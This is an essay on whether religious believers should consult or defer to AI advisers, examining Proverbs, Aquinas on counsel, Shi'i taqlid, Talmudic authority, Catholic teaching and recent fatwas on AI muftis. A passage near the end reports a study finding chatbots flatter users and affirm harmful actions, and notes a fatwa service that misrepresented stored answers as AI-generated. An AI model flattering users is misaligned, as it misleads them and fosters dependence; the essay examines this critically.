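A believer who distrusts an AI's score as a moral adviser may still have a duty to hear its advice. Jews, Christians and Muslims all treat seeking advice as a virtue, and thinking one can do without it as a fault. In Proverbs, a fool's way seems right to him while a wise man listens to advice (12:15), and anyone who trusts his own heart is a fool (28:26). In Qur'an 42:38, the people whom God will reward pray, give to others and consult one another about their affairs. If an AI is wiser than the people who usually give advice, refusing to ask it looks a lot like the fault that Proverbs describes.

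### Rehoboam and Jethro

The usual cautionary tale is the story of Solomon's son Rehoboam, in *1 Kings, Chapter 12* of the US Catholic bishops' (USCCB) online Bible. His subjects ask him to lighten the burdens his father laid on them. The old men who served Solomon advise him to agree, and predict that the people will then serve him forever. Rehoboam ignores them and asks the young men he grew up with, who tell him to threaten the people with scorpions where his father used whips. He follows their advice, and every tribe but Judah deserts him.

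Rehoboam sought advice twice, and seems to have stopped when he heard something he liked. His example counts equally against someone who rejects a wise AI because his friends are more agreeable and someone who keeps rewording his question to a chatbot until he likes the answer.

In USCCB's *Exodus, Chapter 18*, Moses sits from morning until evening settling disputes while people stand and wait. His father-in-law Jethro, a priest of Midian and so an outsider, warns Moses that he will wear himself out. Jethro advises him to choose able, God-fearing men who hate dishonest gain, let them judge the routine cases, and keep the important ones for himself, provided God approves. Moses takes the advice. The English minister Matthew Henry drew this moral in *Matthew Henry's Commentary on Exodus 18:21*: "Those are not wise, who think themselves too wise to be counselled."

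The story supports delegation as well as advice. WideTorah's *Exodus 18:21* includes the commentary of Rashi, an eleventh-century French rabbi. His figures for Jethro's plan add up to 78,600 officials for 600,000 men, or about one man in eight. They can't all have judged as well as Moses, so he gave cases to people who would probably decide them worse than he would, to spare himself and everyone else from exhaustion. That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that a judge must decide every case in person. But Moses chose the men for their character and kept the hard cases himself.

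It is less clear that Moses deferred to Jethro. AlHaTorah's *Did Moshe Need Yitro's Advice?* includes an ancient retelling in which Jethro's arguments convince Moses. If that retelling is right, Moses saw the reasons for himself and did not defer.

### Counsel, judgment and command

Aquinas defines prudence as right reason applied to action, and action takes place in particular situations, which vary without limit. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether docility should be accounted a part of prudence?* (CCEL), he argues that no one person can take in everything relevant to such situations, and certainly not quickly. People therefore need others to teach them, especially the old, who have acquired a sound grasp of what is worth aiming at. He calls readiness to learn from them *docility* and makes it a part of prudence that even the learned need. He also agrees with Aristotle that the unproved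 opinions of experienced and prudent people deserve as much attention as their proofs, so docility can mean heeding a judgment without seeing the reasons for it.

Prudence has three acts, according to New Advent's *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*. A person first takes counsel, which means finding out what she could do, and then judges what she has found. Finally she commands, which means applying that judgment to action. Aquinas considers command the chief act.

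Suppose Miriam is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. She and her children, Daniel and Leah, are discussing whether she should move. They take counsel when they ask a nurse about the options and a neighbour how Miriam manages on bad days. They judge when they conclude that she would do best with a live-in carer. They command when one of them hires the carer.

In New Advent's *Question 51. The virtues which are connected with prudence*, Aquinas assigns deliberating, judging and commanding to different virtues, because people can be good at one and bad at another. *Euboulia* is deliberating well, *synesis* is judging well by the ordinary rules, and *gnome* is judging well in the rare cases that those rules don't cover, such as whether to return goods to their owner when he has become an enemy of one's country. Some people are good at research but lack the sense to judge what they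 find. Others judge correctly but then put off acting, which is a failure of command.

An AI can most easily help with counsel. Aquinas derives *consilium* from sitting together, and says in New Advent's *Question 14. Counsel, which precedes choice* that several people can consider a matter with greater certainty because one notices what another misses. A system that had learned from a million old people's falls might notice much that Miriam's family missed. It could also offer a judgment, since docility includes heeding other people's judgments. Command is different because Aquinas thinks a person commands herself by prudence, and that even a slave has some share in this because he is rational.

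That protects less than it seems to. If Daniel always rang whichever agency the AI named, he would still be giving the command, but he would have delegated the decision, like a parole board member who signs whatever the system recommends. Aquinas also expects people who need guidance to at least know that they need it and be able to tell good counsel from bad. But someone can do both and still follow a good adviser in everything.

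In *Of The Intellectual Virtues*, another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas considers whether living that way is good enough. He answers that a good deed done on another's advice is "not yet quite perfect", because the person's own reason and desire have not fully directed it. A good life requires doing good deeds well, so on his view nobody should rely on an adviser for everything. But he still calls such a deed good and does not forbid it.

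He also holds that counsel concerns means, not ends, but he allows that an end in one inquiry can be a means in another. An AI may therefore be able to advise on some of the most important questions, even when they seem to be about ends. Daniel may treat keeping his mother at home as the end. If he ultimately wants her to be content, staying at home is only one way to achieve that, and an AI could advise him on whether it is the best way.

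### Is it pride to refuse?

With Aquinas's help, an outcome-based critic can accuse Daniel of pride if he won't consult the AI:

1. Nobody can take in everything that bears on a practical decision.
2. So a prudent person listens to those who see more, even when they offer no proof.
3. People who fail to listen do so, according to Aquinas, either because they are lazy or because they despise their teachers out of pride.
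4. Suppose that an AI sees more than Daniel does about old people who fall, and that he knows this.
5. If he isn't lazy and still won't listen, he must be refusing because the adviser is a machine.
6. It is proud to reject better advice because one thinks its source is beneath one.

The critic could cite Balaam, the prophet in Numbers 22 who beats his donkey three times for turning aside. She is avoiding an angel with a drawn sword, whom he hasn't seen. When God lets her speak, she appeals to her record rather than to any wisdom, asking whether she has ever behaved this way before. Balaam admits that she hasn't, which should have made him wonder what she had seen. A believer might reply that God opened the donkey's mouth and does no such thing for chatbots, but Balaam was already wrong to ignore her record before she spoke.

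The fifth step is the weak one. Daniel might refuse because he doubts the AI's figures, or because he thinks he owes his mother his own judgment. He could be mistaken about either without being proud. Humility about one's own wisdom also does not require trusting whoever is cleverest. Aquinas supports docility with the half of Proverbs 3:5 that warns people not to lean on their own prudence, but the other half tells them to trust in the Lord.

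Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Daniel should listen, not that he should do as the AI recommends. Refusing isn't pride if his reason is that the AI lacks something his tradition requires of a counsellor. An article from The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, welcomes AI in medicine but argues that moral judgment can't be outsourced to a machine, because AI "lacks wisdom, moral responsibility, and reverence for God".

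### What a counsellor needs

Sirach, a book of Jewish wisdom that Catholics include in the Bible, gives an unusually full list of requirements for a counsellor. USCCB's *Sirach, Chapter 37* warns that some counsellors "counsel ways of their own", and tells readers to find out first what an adviser wants. It advises against consulting a merchant about business, a coward about war, or one's father-in-law, although Moses took good advice from his. The right person keeps the commandments, is like-minded, and will grieve for you if you fall.

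As with a mufti's humility, each of these qualities rules out a reliable AI only if people value it for its own sake. If they value it as a sign that the advice will be good, a long record of good advice makes the sign unnecessary, just as a patient has little reason to check a surgeon's school reports after a thousand successful operations.

Experience is a sign of wisdom. Aquinas values the opinions of the old because experience gives them insight, and Dallas Medieval Texts' *Counsel (Consilium)*, a medieval entry on advice, recommends an old and experienced counsellor and cites Rehoboam as a warning. But in Job 32, the young man Elihu tells his elders that the old are not always wise. The Bible does command respect for the old as such, but a grandson can show that respect by standing up when his grandfather comes in, without following his medical advice.

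Goodwill, too, is mostly a sign that advice can be trusted. Sirach's merchant is a bad adviser because he has something to sell. Rashi reads Jethro's requirements similarly, taking "able men" to mean rich men who don't need to flatter anyone, and "men of truth" to mean men whose word people can rely on. An AI doesn't stand to inherit anything, but the company behind it may have a great deal to gain. If a chain of care homes supplies the AI free of charge, a family should ask what the chain wants. If the system served old people's interests as well as a devoted friend would, its lack of affection would be no reason to doubt its advice, though it might be a reason to prefer the friend's company.

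A shared stake is harder to dismiss. An adviser who will suffer if you fall has a motive to be careful, but this is an unreliable sign of good advice, since Rehoboam's young friends presumably stood to lose by his ruin and still advised him badly. The grief that Sirach mentions comes after the advice, too late to improve it. He may want a counsellor who shares your trouble. Aquinas similarly says that people take counsel about a friend's affairs because affection makes the two of them, in a way, one. Qur'an 42:38 lists consultation beside prayer and generosity, which Muslims don't value merely as ways to reach better decisions. These texts give believers a reason to consult one another even if a machine is right more often, but not a reason to leave the machine out, since a family can read an AI's report and still talk the decision over together.

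Fear of God could be a means to good judgment or part of wisdom itself. Henry values it as a safeguard against corruption, because a God-fearing judge will not dare to do a base thing even in secret. In St. Mary's University's *Sirach (Selections)*, fear of the Lord is both the root of wisdom and its crown. If it is the root, good judgment grows from it, and an AI that judged well without it would be a surprising counterexample. If it is the crown, it may be part of wisdom itself, in which case The Gospel Coalition's article is right that AI lacks wisdom, however good its answers are. The strong form of the outperformance assumption would then be false by definition, though Daniel would still have to decide what to do with the AI's good answers.

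Aquinas offers the objector a more useful distinction. He thinks wicked people can plan well for a particular good, as a prudent sailor does, but only good people take counsel well about life as a whole, because judging what is worth pursuing depends on having the right desires. He adds that good people may take bad counsel about trade or war. So Miriam's family could ask an AI how to prevent falls while doubting its view of what her last years are for. A better record on falls would not remove that doubt. The strong form of the assumption would remove it if bad desires matter only because they lead people to wrong conclusions.

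### Listening without obeying

Suppose the family consults an AI that predicts injuries to old people better than any nurse. It puts Miriam's chance of a serious injury in the next year at 30% if nothing changes, 18% with a live-in carer and 12% in a care home, and it recommends the care home. Daniel says no machine knows his mother, and he wants to ignore the recommendation.

He should consider the figures alongside what he knows about his mother, rather than treat that knowledge as a reason to avoid them. Sirach first sends his readers to a good counsellor, then tells them to heed their own hearts, which can reveal their situation "better than seven sentinels on a tower", and finally tells them to pray.

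The family has taken counsel if some answer from the AI could have changed its plans. It has obeyed if nothing the family knew could have led it to reject the AI's answer, so that the AI's judgment preempted its own. The family can take counsel without obeying. It could accept all three forecasts and still reject the recommendation, which also depends on whether a six-point difference in risk matters more than Miriam's kitchen, her neighbours and her seat in church.

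Qur'an 3:159 makes a similar separation. God tells Muhammad to consult his companions, but leaves the decision to him and tells him to trust in God once he has made it. Muslim commentators connect the verse with the battle of Uhud. Muhammad had wanted to stay in Medina, but he went along with companions who wanted to march out, and the Muslims lost. Since their advice had just turned out badly, getting the right answer can hardly be the only reason for a prophet to keep consulting them.

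In Miriam's family, the decision is hers if her mind is sound. Misacor's *Sirach 33:19* tells people not to give a son, wife, brother or friend power over them as long as they live. By that standard Daniel and Leah are only advisers, like the AI, and they have more to gain from the outcome than it does. Care-home fees would use up the value of the house that Daniel hopes to inherit, and Leah, who lives abroad, would worry less if her mother moved. Miriam should ask what each of them wants. She should also consider how her choice would affect them, since Aquinas recognizes a *domestic prudence* that aims at the good of the whole household. If she then chooses the live-in carer, it would be unfair to call that pride, because she is accepting a risk of serious injury to herself that is six percentage points higher so that she can stay at home.

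Suppose instead that Miriam's mind fails and her children have to choose. Sirach, in a passage on Intertextual Bible, tells a child to be patient with an ageing father whose mind is failing, and not to despise him. Daniel and Leah should still care what their mother would have wanted, but they would now be taking risks with her bones, not their own. Under the strong form of the assumption, the AI also judges better than they do what those six points are worth to her. If Daniel overruled it because he wanted the decision to be his own work, Miriam would bear the risk, like the pupils of the head teacher who judged for herself. He would have a better reason if he knew something the AI hadn't been told, for example that after his father died in a care home, he promised his mother she would never have to live in one. He should then tell the AI about the promise and ask again. Unlike Rehoboam,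 who also asked twice, he would have a new fact to offer the second time.

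## Do religious authorities set a precedent for deferring to AI?

Miriam's family is free to reject the AI's advice. Believers have less freedom once a jurist, a rabbinic court or a bishop has ruled. Suppose Hasan, a hypothetical Shi'i Muslim accountant, wants to know whether he may take out an ordinary mortgage. He looks up his ayatollah's ruling and obeys it, without asking for the proofs or weighing it against his own opinion.

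An outcome-based critic can accuse Hasan of inconsistency if he refuses to follow an AI. Hasan already lets an ayatollah's judgment replace his own, presumably because the ayatollah knows religious law better than he does. If an AI knew it better still, he should follow the AI for the same reason. The critic can make the same charge against a Catholic who accepts her bishop's teaching or a Jew who takes her questions to a rabbi.

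The charge of inconsistency does rule out the objection that adults should never accept moral conclusions on trust, because Hasan, like a believer who takes God's word about right and wrong, accepts some that way himself. But the critic only assumes a reason for Hasan's deference. A private obeys his lieutenant even when the sergeant is the better soldier, so his obedience doesn't commit him to obeying every good soldier he meets. Whether Hasan is inconsistent depends on why believers follow religious authorities.

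### The most learned jurist

Muslims who can't derive rulings from the sources usually practise taqlid, which means accepting a jurist's ruling without examining the evidence for it. Al-Ghazali defended it by arguing that if everyone had to become a jurist, nobody would farm or practise a trade. Its critics include Ibn Hazm in eleventh-century Spain and Muhammad al-Shawkani in Yemen some eight hundred years later. They often cite Qur'an 9:31, which condemns people who took their rabbis and monks as lords beside God. Ibn Hazm thought a layman should ask the mufti whether a ruling comes from God and his messenger, and accept it if the mufti says yes. This still resembles taqlid, because the layman takes the mufti's word about the source. Ibn Hazm might have preferred an AI that showed the layman the verse behind each ruling.

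Twelver Shi'a, who form the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, have especially exact rules about whom to follow, and they call the jurist they follow a *marja*. According to *Islamic Laws*, the manual of Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, a believer has three options in matters of religious law. He can become a *mujtahid* (a jurist able to derive rulings himself), follow one, or take precautions, such as avoiding whatever some jurists forbid. He must not follow anyone on the fundamentals of the religion, which he should accept from his own insight.

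A mujtahid whom others follow must be an adult man, sane, a Twelver, of legitimate birth, alive, and just, meaning that he does what the law requires and avoids what it forbids. If Hasan knows that jurists disagree about everyday matters, he must follow the most learned of those who qualify, and he can rely on experts to tell him who that is.

WikiShia's *Following the Most Learned* lists the usual arguments for the rule of following the most learned jurist: his ruling is likely to be closest to God's actual ruling, and in every specialized field, sensible people go to the best expert when experts disagree. A minority of jurists reject the rule, pointing out that the verses and hadiths about following jurists don't mention it and that believers used to ask whichever scholar was at hand.

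Suppose someone could mark candidates out of 100. Jurist A would get 95, B 90, C 85 and an AI 99. B and C are upright, but A cheats his tenants. Hasan must follow B, because A is not just and the AI fails nearly all the personal conditions. C is more pious than B, but that doesn't put him ahead of B, at least for those who agree with the medieval jurist al-Allama al-Hilli, who ranked learning above piety.

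So Hasan can refuse the AI without contradicting himself, because learning decides only among men who meet the other conditions. But the arguments for preferring B to C are also arguments for preferring the AI to B. If Hasan wants the ruling closest to God's, he needs a separate reason to exclude the candidate whose rulings come closest. Legitimate birth is hardly a sign of accuracy. Justice may be one, since an unjust man might sell his rulings, but we already know the AI's accuracy from its score. Jurists can reply that the conditions come from revelation and consensus, not from a theory of expertise. That position is consistent, but it means Hasan must follow a jurist who scores nine marks out of a hundred lower than the AI.

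Other rules in Sistani's manual are more favorable to AI. If the jurist Hasan follows dies but was more learned than the living jurists, Hasan must keep following him. A dead jurist can't listen to Hasan's circumstances or correct his own mistakes, so his authority can continue without his being able to do either. If someone follows no jurist but happens to perform his religious duties correctly, those duties still count. Hasan may also learn a ruling from anyone whose word he trusts, or from a manual he is confident is correct. An AI that accurately reported Sistani's rulings could presumably serve as such a manual. It could also collect the opinions of many jurists, which would make precaution easier for people who don't want to follow any one of them.

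Takhshid (2025), in *ChatGPT and the Marjaʿ*, also compares chatbots that answer routine questions to the manuals. She treats new questions, such as how an astronaut should pray, as the hard case. She quotes the head of an association of legal theorists at the seminary in Qom, Iran, who said that AI may soon be able to derive rulings. He thought one could argue that following a correct ruling is following the law, whoever or whatever found it, but left open whether AI could count as a mujtahid. Latifi (2024), in *Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Process of Shi'i Ijtihad*, notes that a jurist gets his licence by winning the trust of senior scholars, with no fixed procedure. An AI might conceivably win that trust too, but Latifi thinks the larger question is whether a mujtahid has to be human.

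Takhshid doubts that AI will replace the marja altogether. In 1891 Mirza Shirazi forbade tobacco to protest a British monopoly on the Iranian trade, and the boycott that followed shook the country. She argues that a chatbot would probably not have issued such a ruling, and that believers would not have obeyed one that did. Better AI might overturn the first claim, but the second is stronger because a boycott works only if each person expects the others to join, and a correct answer can't create that expectation the way a leader they all trust can.

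### Why the rabbis overruled heaven

Deuteronomy 17:8-13 tells Israelites to take cases too hard for their local judges to the priests and the judge then in office, and to do exactly as they rule, on pain of death. The Talmud infers that Jephthah, a rash and minor leader, had the same authority in his day as the great prophet Samuel had in his, because people can only go to the judges they have. On this view authority comes with the office, so a poor judge has as much as a good one.

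The rabbis disagreed about how far obedience should go. According to Sifre, an early commentary, people must obey the judges even if they seem to say that right is left. The Jerusalem Talmud requires obedience only when the judges say that right is right, which fits better with the rule that a scholar who knows the court is mistaken has no excuse for following it.

A famous story about rabbinic authority, in Bava Metzia 59b, concerns the oven of Akhnai. Rabbi Eliezer holds that an oven built from separate pieces cannot become ritually impure, and his colleagues disagree. When his arguments fail, he calls on miracles. A carob tree leaps from its place, a stream runs backwards, and the walls of the study house start to lean. Finally, a voice from heaven announces that Eliezer is always right about the law. Rabbi Joshua answers by quoting Deuteronomy, that the Torah "is not in heaven". Rabbi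 Jeremiah later explains that God gave the Torah at Sinai, and that under its rules judges must follow the majority. The prophet Elijah reports that God laughed and said his children had defeated him.

No AI will have a better claim to accuracy than that voice. The sages don't doubt where it comes from but still refuse to let it decide. If they were right, an AI would not get a vote in a rabbinic court even under the strong form of the outperformance assumption. The story is the best precedent in any of these traditions for a duty-based objection, because it treats judging the law as a task that God gave to people and did not take back.

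The story is a weaker precedent for refusing to listen. A leaping tree isn't evidence about an oven, but an AI could offer arguments, and the sages were willing to hear Eliezer's. If an AI convinced them, they would still be the ones ruling. The story also shows that overruling the better judge can do harm. The sages excommunicate Eliezer, and a wave then threatens to drown their leader, Rabban Gamliel. He pleads that he acted only to keep disputes from multiplying in Israel. The sea grows calm, but he dies later, after Eliezer prays in grief. Preventing disputes is a good reason for a court to stand by its majority, but it would be little comfort to a patient whose doctors had outvoted a correct diagnosis.

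A heavenly voice does help to settle the law in another dispute, between the schools of Hillel and Shammai. According to Eruvin 13b, they argued for three years until a voice declared that both taught the words of the living God but that the law followed Hillel's school. The Talmud explains that the law followed Hillel's scholars because they were gentle and patient, and taught their opponents' opinions before their own. Yet Yevamot 14a describes Shammai's scholars as sharper, though fewer. The Tosafists, medieval commentators, suggest that this voice counted because it sided with the majority. In their view, people had needed it only because they wondered whether the sharper school should prevail over the larger one.

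The cleverer school, Shammai's, lost to Hillel's, which supports the objection to deferring to AI. But the Talmud's explanation raises the same question as a mufti's humility, which is whether humility is valued for itself or because it reduces mistakes. The passage adds that God raises up those who lower themselves, which suggests that Hillel's scholars won as a reward for humility, and an AI can't earn that reward by getting more answers right. If they won instead because people who study the other side's case make fewer mistakes, a critic of the objection can point out that a chatbot will present the opposing view first whenever asked.

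Modern rabbis have no high court, and Rabbi Michael Abraham concludes in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings* that their office gives them no authority. People follow them for their expertise in *halakhah*, Jewish law, so he sees no bar to following a machine with the same expertise. He suggests giving it the rabbinic ordination exams. Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, whom he quotes, insists that halakhah requires human reason. Ariel cites the late Rabbi Menashe Klein, who preferred a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake to one checked by a computer that didn't. Abraham calls that absurd, and human inspection doesn't seem to make a scroll with a wrong letter any better.

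Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* gives Klein's side a better argument. A *posek* is a rabbi who issues rulings. The article would let an AI with perfect recall of all rabbinic literature tell people what existing books say, but not issue new rulings. A rabbi who declares a chicken kosher makes it kosher for the person who asked, rather than just reporting its status, and the article suggests that only someone bound by the commandments can do that. If so, no improvement in AI would qualify it to issue new rulings. But the article compares AI to a learned gentile, and its author admits to knowing no text that bars a gentile from ruling, so the argument rests on a theory of what rulings do.

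Other rabbis worry that AI will misjudge the person asking. Setting aside AI's present errors, Raskin argues in *AI Paskening Halacha* that it is limited in assessing a questioner's level of observance, which affects the answer. Abraham replies that a rabbi should lay out the options and their drawbacks and let the questioner choose. In a later column, *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, he concedes that even presenting the options can require first-hand understanding. For example, a rabbi who never lived in a wartime ghetto may not grasp what theft meant there. This limitation applies to humans who lack the relevant experience as well as to machines, and Abraham thinks an AI might learn to take account of people's feelings even if it has none itself.

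### Catholic assent and Catholic conscience

In *Lumen Gentium*, its 1964 constitution on the Church, the Second Vatican Council asked Catholics for different degrees of assent to different teachings (paragraph 25). They owe the assent of faith to what the pope, or the bishops together with him, define as binding on the whole Church. The council taught that the Holy Spirit protects these definitions from error. Catholics owe the pope's ordinary teaching a "religious submission of mind and will", which varies with the kind of document, how often he repeats a point and how he words it. This ordinary teaching can be wrong, and in 1990 the Vatican's doctrinal office acknowledged that some official documents on practical matters might be deficient.

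The council based this authority on office and on the help that, Catholics believe, Christ promised to the apostles and their successors. A theologian doesn't outrank a bishop by being more intelligent, and an AI wouldn't either. But the promised help doesn't replace study. The pope and bishops receive no new revelation, and the council expected them to investigate the existing revelation by suitable means, which could include an AI that knew every sermon of the early Church.

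John Henry Newman, an English convert who later became a cardinal, explained how this obedience leaves room for conscience. The politician William Gladstone had charged that Catholics lost their mental freedom when they accepted papal infallibility. Newman replied in his *Letter to the Duke of Norfolk* (1875) that infallible teaching concerns general truths, while conscience concerns what a person should do here and now, so the two can't directly conflict. He added that a pope's particular orders can be wrong, and that a Catholic who is convinced that obeying one would be a sin must refuse.

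If the pope's orders don't preempt a Catholic's conscience, an AI's recommendations certainly don't. But Newman criticized people who call their own wishes conscience. He put the burden of proof on anyone who would disobey the pope, and expected serious thought, prayer and every available means of reaching a right judgment. If AI judgment outperforms human judgment, consulting the AI is one of those means.

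Catholics have also deferred to people for their learning rather than their office. In 1831 a Vatican tribunal, the Apostolic Penitentiary, told a French archbishop to leave alone confessors who followed the opinions of the moral theologian Alphonsus Liguori without weighing his reasons. It ruled this way because the Holy See had found nothing in Liguori's writings that deserved censure. Liguori had been a bishop, but he had been dead for over forty years, and the confessors were relying on his books. The Church could in principle examine an AI's answers and give confessors the same permission. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike Liguori's books, an AI model can be changed by its developer after the Church has examined its answers.

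### Would better performance be enough?

| Who rules | Source of authority | Accountability | Scope | Would better performance alone transfer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelver marja | Superior learning, among jurists who meet the personal conditions | Answers to God, and loses followers if he stops being just | Religious law, not the fundamentals of belief | No, though it decides between qualified jurists |
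| Ancient rabbinic high court | Appointment under Deuteronomy, and a majority vote | Offerings for some mistaken rulings | Disputed points of law | No |
| Modern rabbi | Expertise, for Abraham; also a place in the covenant, for Jewish Vues | His reputation and his community | Questions people bring him | Yes, for Abraham; not for new rulings, for Jewish Vues |
| Pope and bishops | Office and the promised help of the Spirit | God, and for bishops also the pope | Faith and morals | No |
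| Theologian such as Liguori | Learning that the Holy See has checked | The Holy See, which can withdraw approval | Disputed questions in the confessional | No, because someone must approve it |

So most of these believers can follow religious authorities and refuse to defer to AI without being inconsistent. The exception is a Jew who agrees with Abraham about why people follow rabbis but still refuses to defer to a machine with better judgment.

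The column on accountability gives Hasan a further reply. *Following a Mujtahid*, a page of answers on Sistani's website, compares taqlid to placing responsibility for one's deeds on the jurist's shoulders. An AI can't take on that responsibility. Latifi recalls that thousands of Iraqis went to war against the Islamic State group after Sistani called on them to fight, and that many died. He asks who would be responsible if an AI issued a ruling like that by mistake. This is a strong reason not to follow an AI when no person is responsible for its rulings, but a weaker reason not to follow a council of jurists that checked an AI's rulings and issued them in its own name.

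None of this helps a believer who wants to keep AI out of hospitals. Catholics don't believe that the Holy Spirit's promised help extends to medical diagnosis, and the rule of following the majority, which Jewish tradition traces to Sinai, doesn't cover it either. Doctors have authority over diagnosis mainly because they know more than their patients, so a patient who defers to them for that reason does face the critic's question when a machine knows more than the doctors. A parole board is a harder case because its members, like religious authorities, hold an office.

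### Rulings about AI that issues rulings

These traditions could reject AI muftis and AI rabbis without mentioning any errors, but Muslim authorities have relied heavily on AI's faults in their arguments. In its undated fatwa *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar Al-Ifta, forbids relying on AI for fatwas, partly because the answers may contradict established rulings and "no current applications" match a qualified scholar's flexibility. Neither reason would apply if AI's judgment were better than a human scholar's. But Dar Al-Ifta also gives a reason that would still apply. It describes the mufti as an heir of the prophets who signs on God's behalf, and says that people can't rely on someone who lacks the required character, even if he can derive rulings.

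In January 2026 the same body forbade relying entirely on AI to interpret the Qur'an, as Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reported. The reasons in Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* are almost all about performance, such as unknown sources and answers that nobody can verify. Uzbekistan's Fatwa Center has likewise ruled against seeking religious answers from chatbots, according to Darakchi's *Can I get answers to religious questions from ChatGPT?*

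In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, al-Sharif (2026), a researcher for Jordan's fatwa department, argues that AI may help with a mufti's research but may not issue the fatwa. Koutoub Moustapha Sano, the Fiqh Academy's secretary general, takes much the same view. Al-Sharif adds that a mufti may not relay a ruling whose context and effects he doesn't understand, which rules out signing whatever the system writes.

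In a May 2025 resolution, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy permitted AI in general, on conditions such as honesty and the prevention of harm, but did not address fatwas issued by machines. It also recommended a study of whether the law should treat AI as a legal person, which bears on whether a machine could ever be held responsible for a ruling. Governments seem more interested in using AI to assist muftis than to replace them. Officials from the United Arab Emirates and Egypt met in Cairo in August 2025 to discuss using it this way, according to TechNave's *UAE and Egypt explore AI to modernise fatwa delivery* (2025).

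Jewish opinion has come mainly from individual rabbis and writers. The winter 2025-26 issue of Scribe Quarterly traces a rabbi's authority to his teachers and to demonstrated skill, and asks whether a chatbot has either. A chatbot could acquire the skill, but companies rarely reveal which texts they trained it on, so nobody can trace its teachers. In an interview published in September 2025, Pope Leo told the journalist Elise Ann Allen that he had refused a request to authorize an artificial pope to answer questions online. He said that a pope is among the last people an avatar should represent.

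Several tools have launched and since closed. Dubai's government launched Virtual Ifta' in 2019 as the world's first AI fatwa service. It only matched each question to an answer already on file, yet it told users that AI had generated the answers. It closed within two years. Latifi blames distrust, citing a survey of English-speaking Sunni Facebook users in which 96.3% said they would not trust a fatwa issued by a computer. Pimentel, in *Chat GPMufti*, says the government turned to business uses of AI instead. Both explanations may be right, but the survey predates ChatGPT, and people who say they distrust AI advice often follow it anyway.

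In February 2023, Fardeem Munir launched HadithGPT, a chatbot built on hadiths, which are reports of Muhammad's words and deeds. At one point 100,000 people used it in a month, according to The National's *Religious GPT* (2023). The moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations webinar *Religion and AI* recalled that Muslims immediately objected that the chatbot was inaccurate, relied on hadiths alone and disregarded the scholarly tradition. Munir told The National that users had begun asking subtle legal questions, which AI couldn't answer, and that an answer would not have been valid even if it could. He shut the chatbot down, then relaunched it with tighter limits and a notice telling users to consult real scholars.

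Munir's second reason is the one that would still hold if AI improved, but a notice may do little to enforce it. Someone like Hasan, who wants to know what his ayatollah ruled about mortgages, can't easily tell whether a chatbot has looked up the ruling or produced its own.

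## How could people test an adviser wiser than themselves?

The people who most need a wiser adviser are usually the least able to check its advice. Hasan could settle his doubt about the chatbot by looking up its answer in his ayatollah's manual. But no manual covers questions that no jurist has answered, and he would most want a wiser adviser for those.

People can sometimes recognize a good answer that they would never have found themselves. In 2 Samuel 12, King David has taken another man's wife and had the man killed. The prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who stole a poor man's only lamb. David says the thief deserves to die, and Nathan answers, "You are the man." David needed Nathan's help to see his own guilt, but he could then judge for himself that Nathan was right.

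Two chapters later, a woman from Tekoa uses the same method on David. Coached by his general, she invents a story about her sons and persuades David to bring home his exiled son Absalom, who later starts a civil war against him. Both stories convinced David, so being convinced is weak evidence that an adviser is right, especially when the adviser is cleverer than the listener.

Jews and Christians faced this problem early because prophets claimed to know what nobody else could. The tests they developed look for different faults.

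### When the prediction comes true

In USCCB's *Deuteronomy 18*, Moses says that a prophet who invents messages from God must die, but that God will hold people accountable if they ignore a true prophet. So the Israelites can't stay safe by ignoring every prophet. Moses tells them that if a prophet's prediction fails, the message did not come from God.

Moses's test, which checks whether a prophet's predictions come true, can expose a false prophet but can't prove that a prophet is true, since Moses doesn't say that every successful prediction comes from God. It also works only after the event, and it can go wrong when people act on a warning. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, but the Ninevites repented and God spared them. On a simple reading of the test, Jonah was a false prophet. An AI that predicted an old woman's fall would also look mistaken if her family then fitted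 handrails that prevented it.

USCCB's *Deuteronomy 13* (13:1-5 in most English Bibles) describes a prophet whose sign comes true but who urges people to worship other gods. Moses explains that God is using the prophet to test whether the people love God.

Moses denies that accuracy is enough. The sign shows that the prophet can foresee something, but not that he wants what his listeners should want. Suppose a broker is right about share prices for ten years and then tells a client to put her mother's savings into a company he secretly owns. His record is good evidence that he understands shares, but very little evidence that he is honest.

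Commentators have disagreed about whether such a prophet could exist. According to *Matthew Henry's Commentary*, Moses imagines the case partly to strengthen the warning, so that people would refuse to follow such a man even if he worked a true miracle. In the Talmud, Rabbi Akiva says that God would never work wonders for a false prophet. He concludes that the passage must be about someone who was a true prophet when he gave the sign and became a false one later, such as Jeremiah's rival Hananiah. On Akiva's reading, the prophet's record was genuine but out of date, as an AI's record can be after its developer replaces the model.

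### Welcome news

In USCCB's *Jeremiah 28*, Jeremiah answers Hananiah's promise of a quick end to the exile with "Amen", because he hopes it is true. But he says that earlier prophets foretold war, disaster and pestilence, and only for prophets who promise peace does he set the test of waiting to see whether the prophecy comes true. This puts the burden of proof on advisers who tell people what they want to hear, which is sensible because people are less likely to check such messages.

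Like Hananiah, chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Its two experiments had 1,604 participants, and in one of them people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Flattering models made participants less inclined to act for others' benefit. Yet participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again. A company that trains its adviser to earn high ratings may therefore be training it to flatter.

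Jeremiah's rule, that a prophet who promises peace should be believed only once peace comes, is mainly useful for deciding which advice to examine hardest. It doesn't show that bad news is true, and it can delay trust in good news that is. When the Assyrians threatened Jerusalem, Isaiah promised King Hezekiah that they would not take it, and they didn't. If Hezekiah had waited for proof, he might have surrendered. An adviser who knows the rule could also gain trust by being harsh.

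### Good fruit and good beginnings

In USCCB's *Matthew 7*, Jesus warns against false prophets who come in sheep's clothing and says people will know them by their fruits. He later says he will reject some people who prophesied, drove out demons and did mighty deeds in his name, because they were evildoers. This counts against reading the remark about fruits as permission to judge an adviser by results alone, as an outcome-based critic might.

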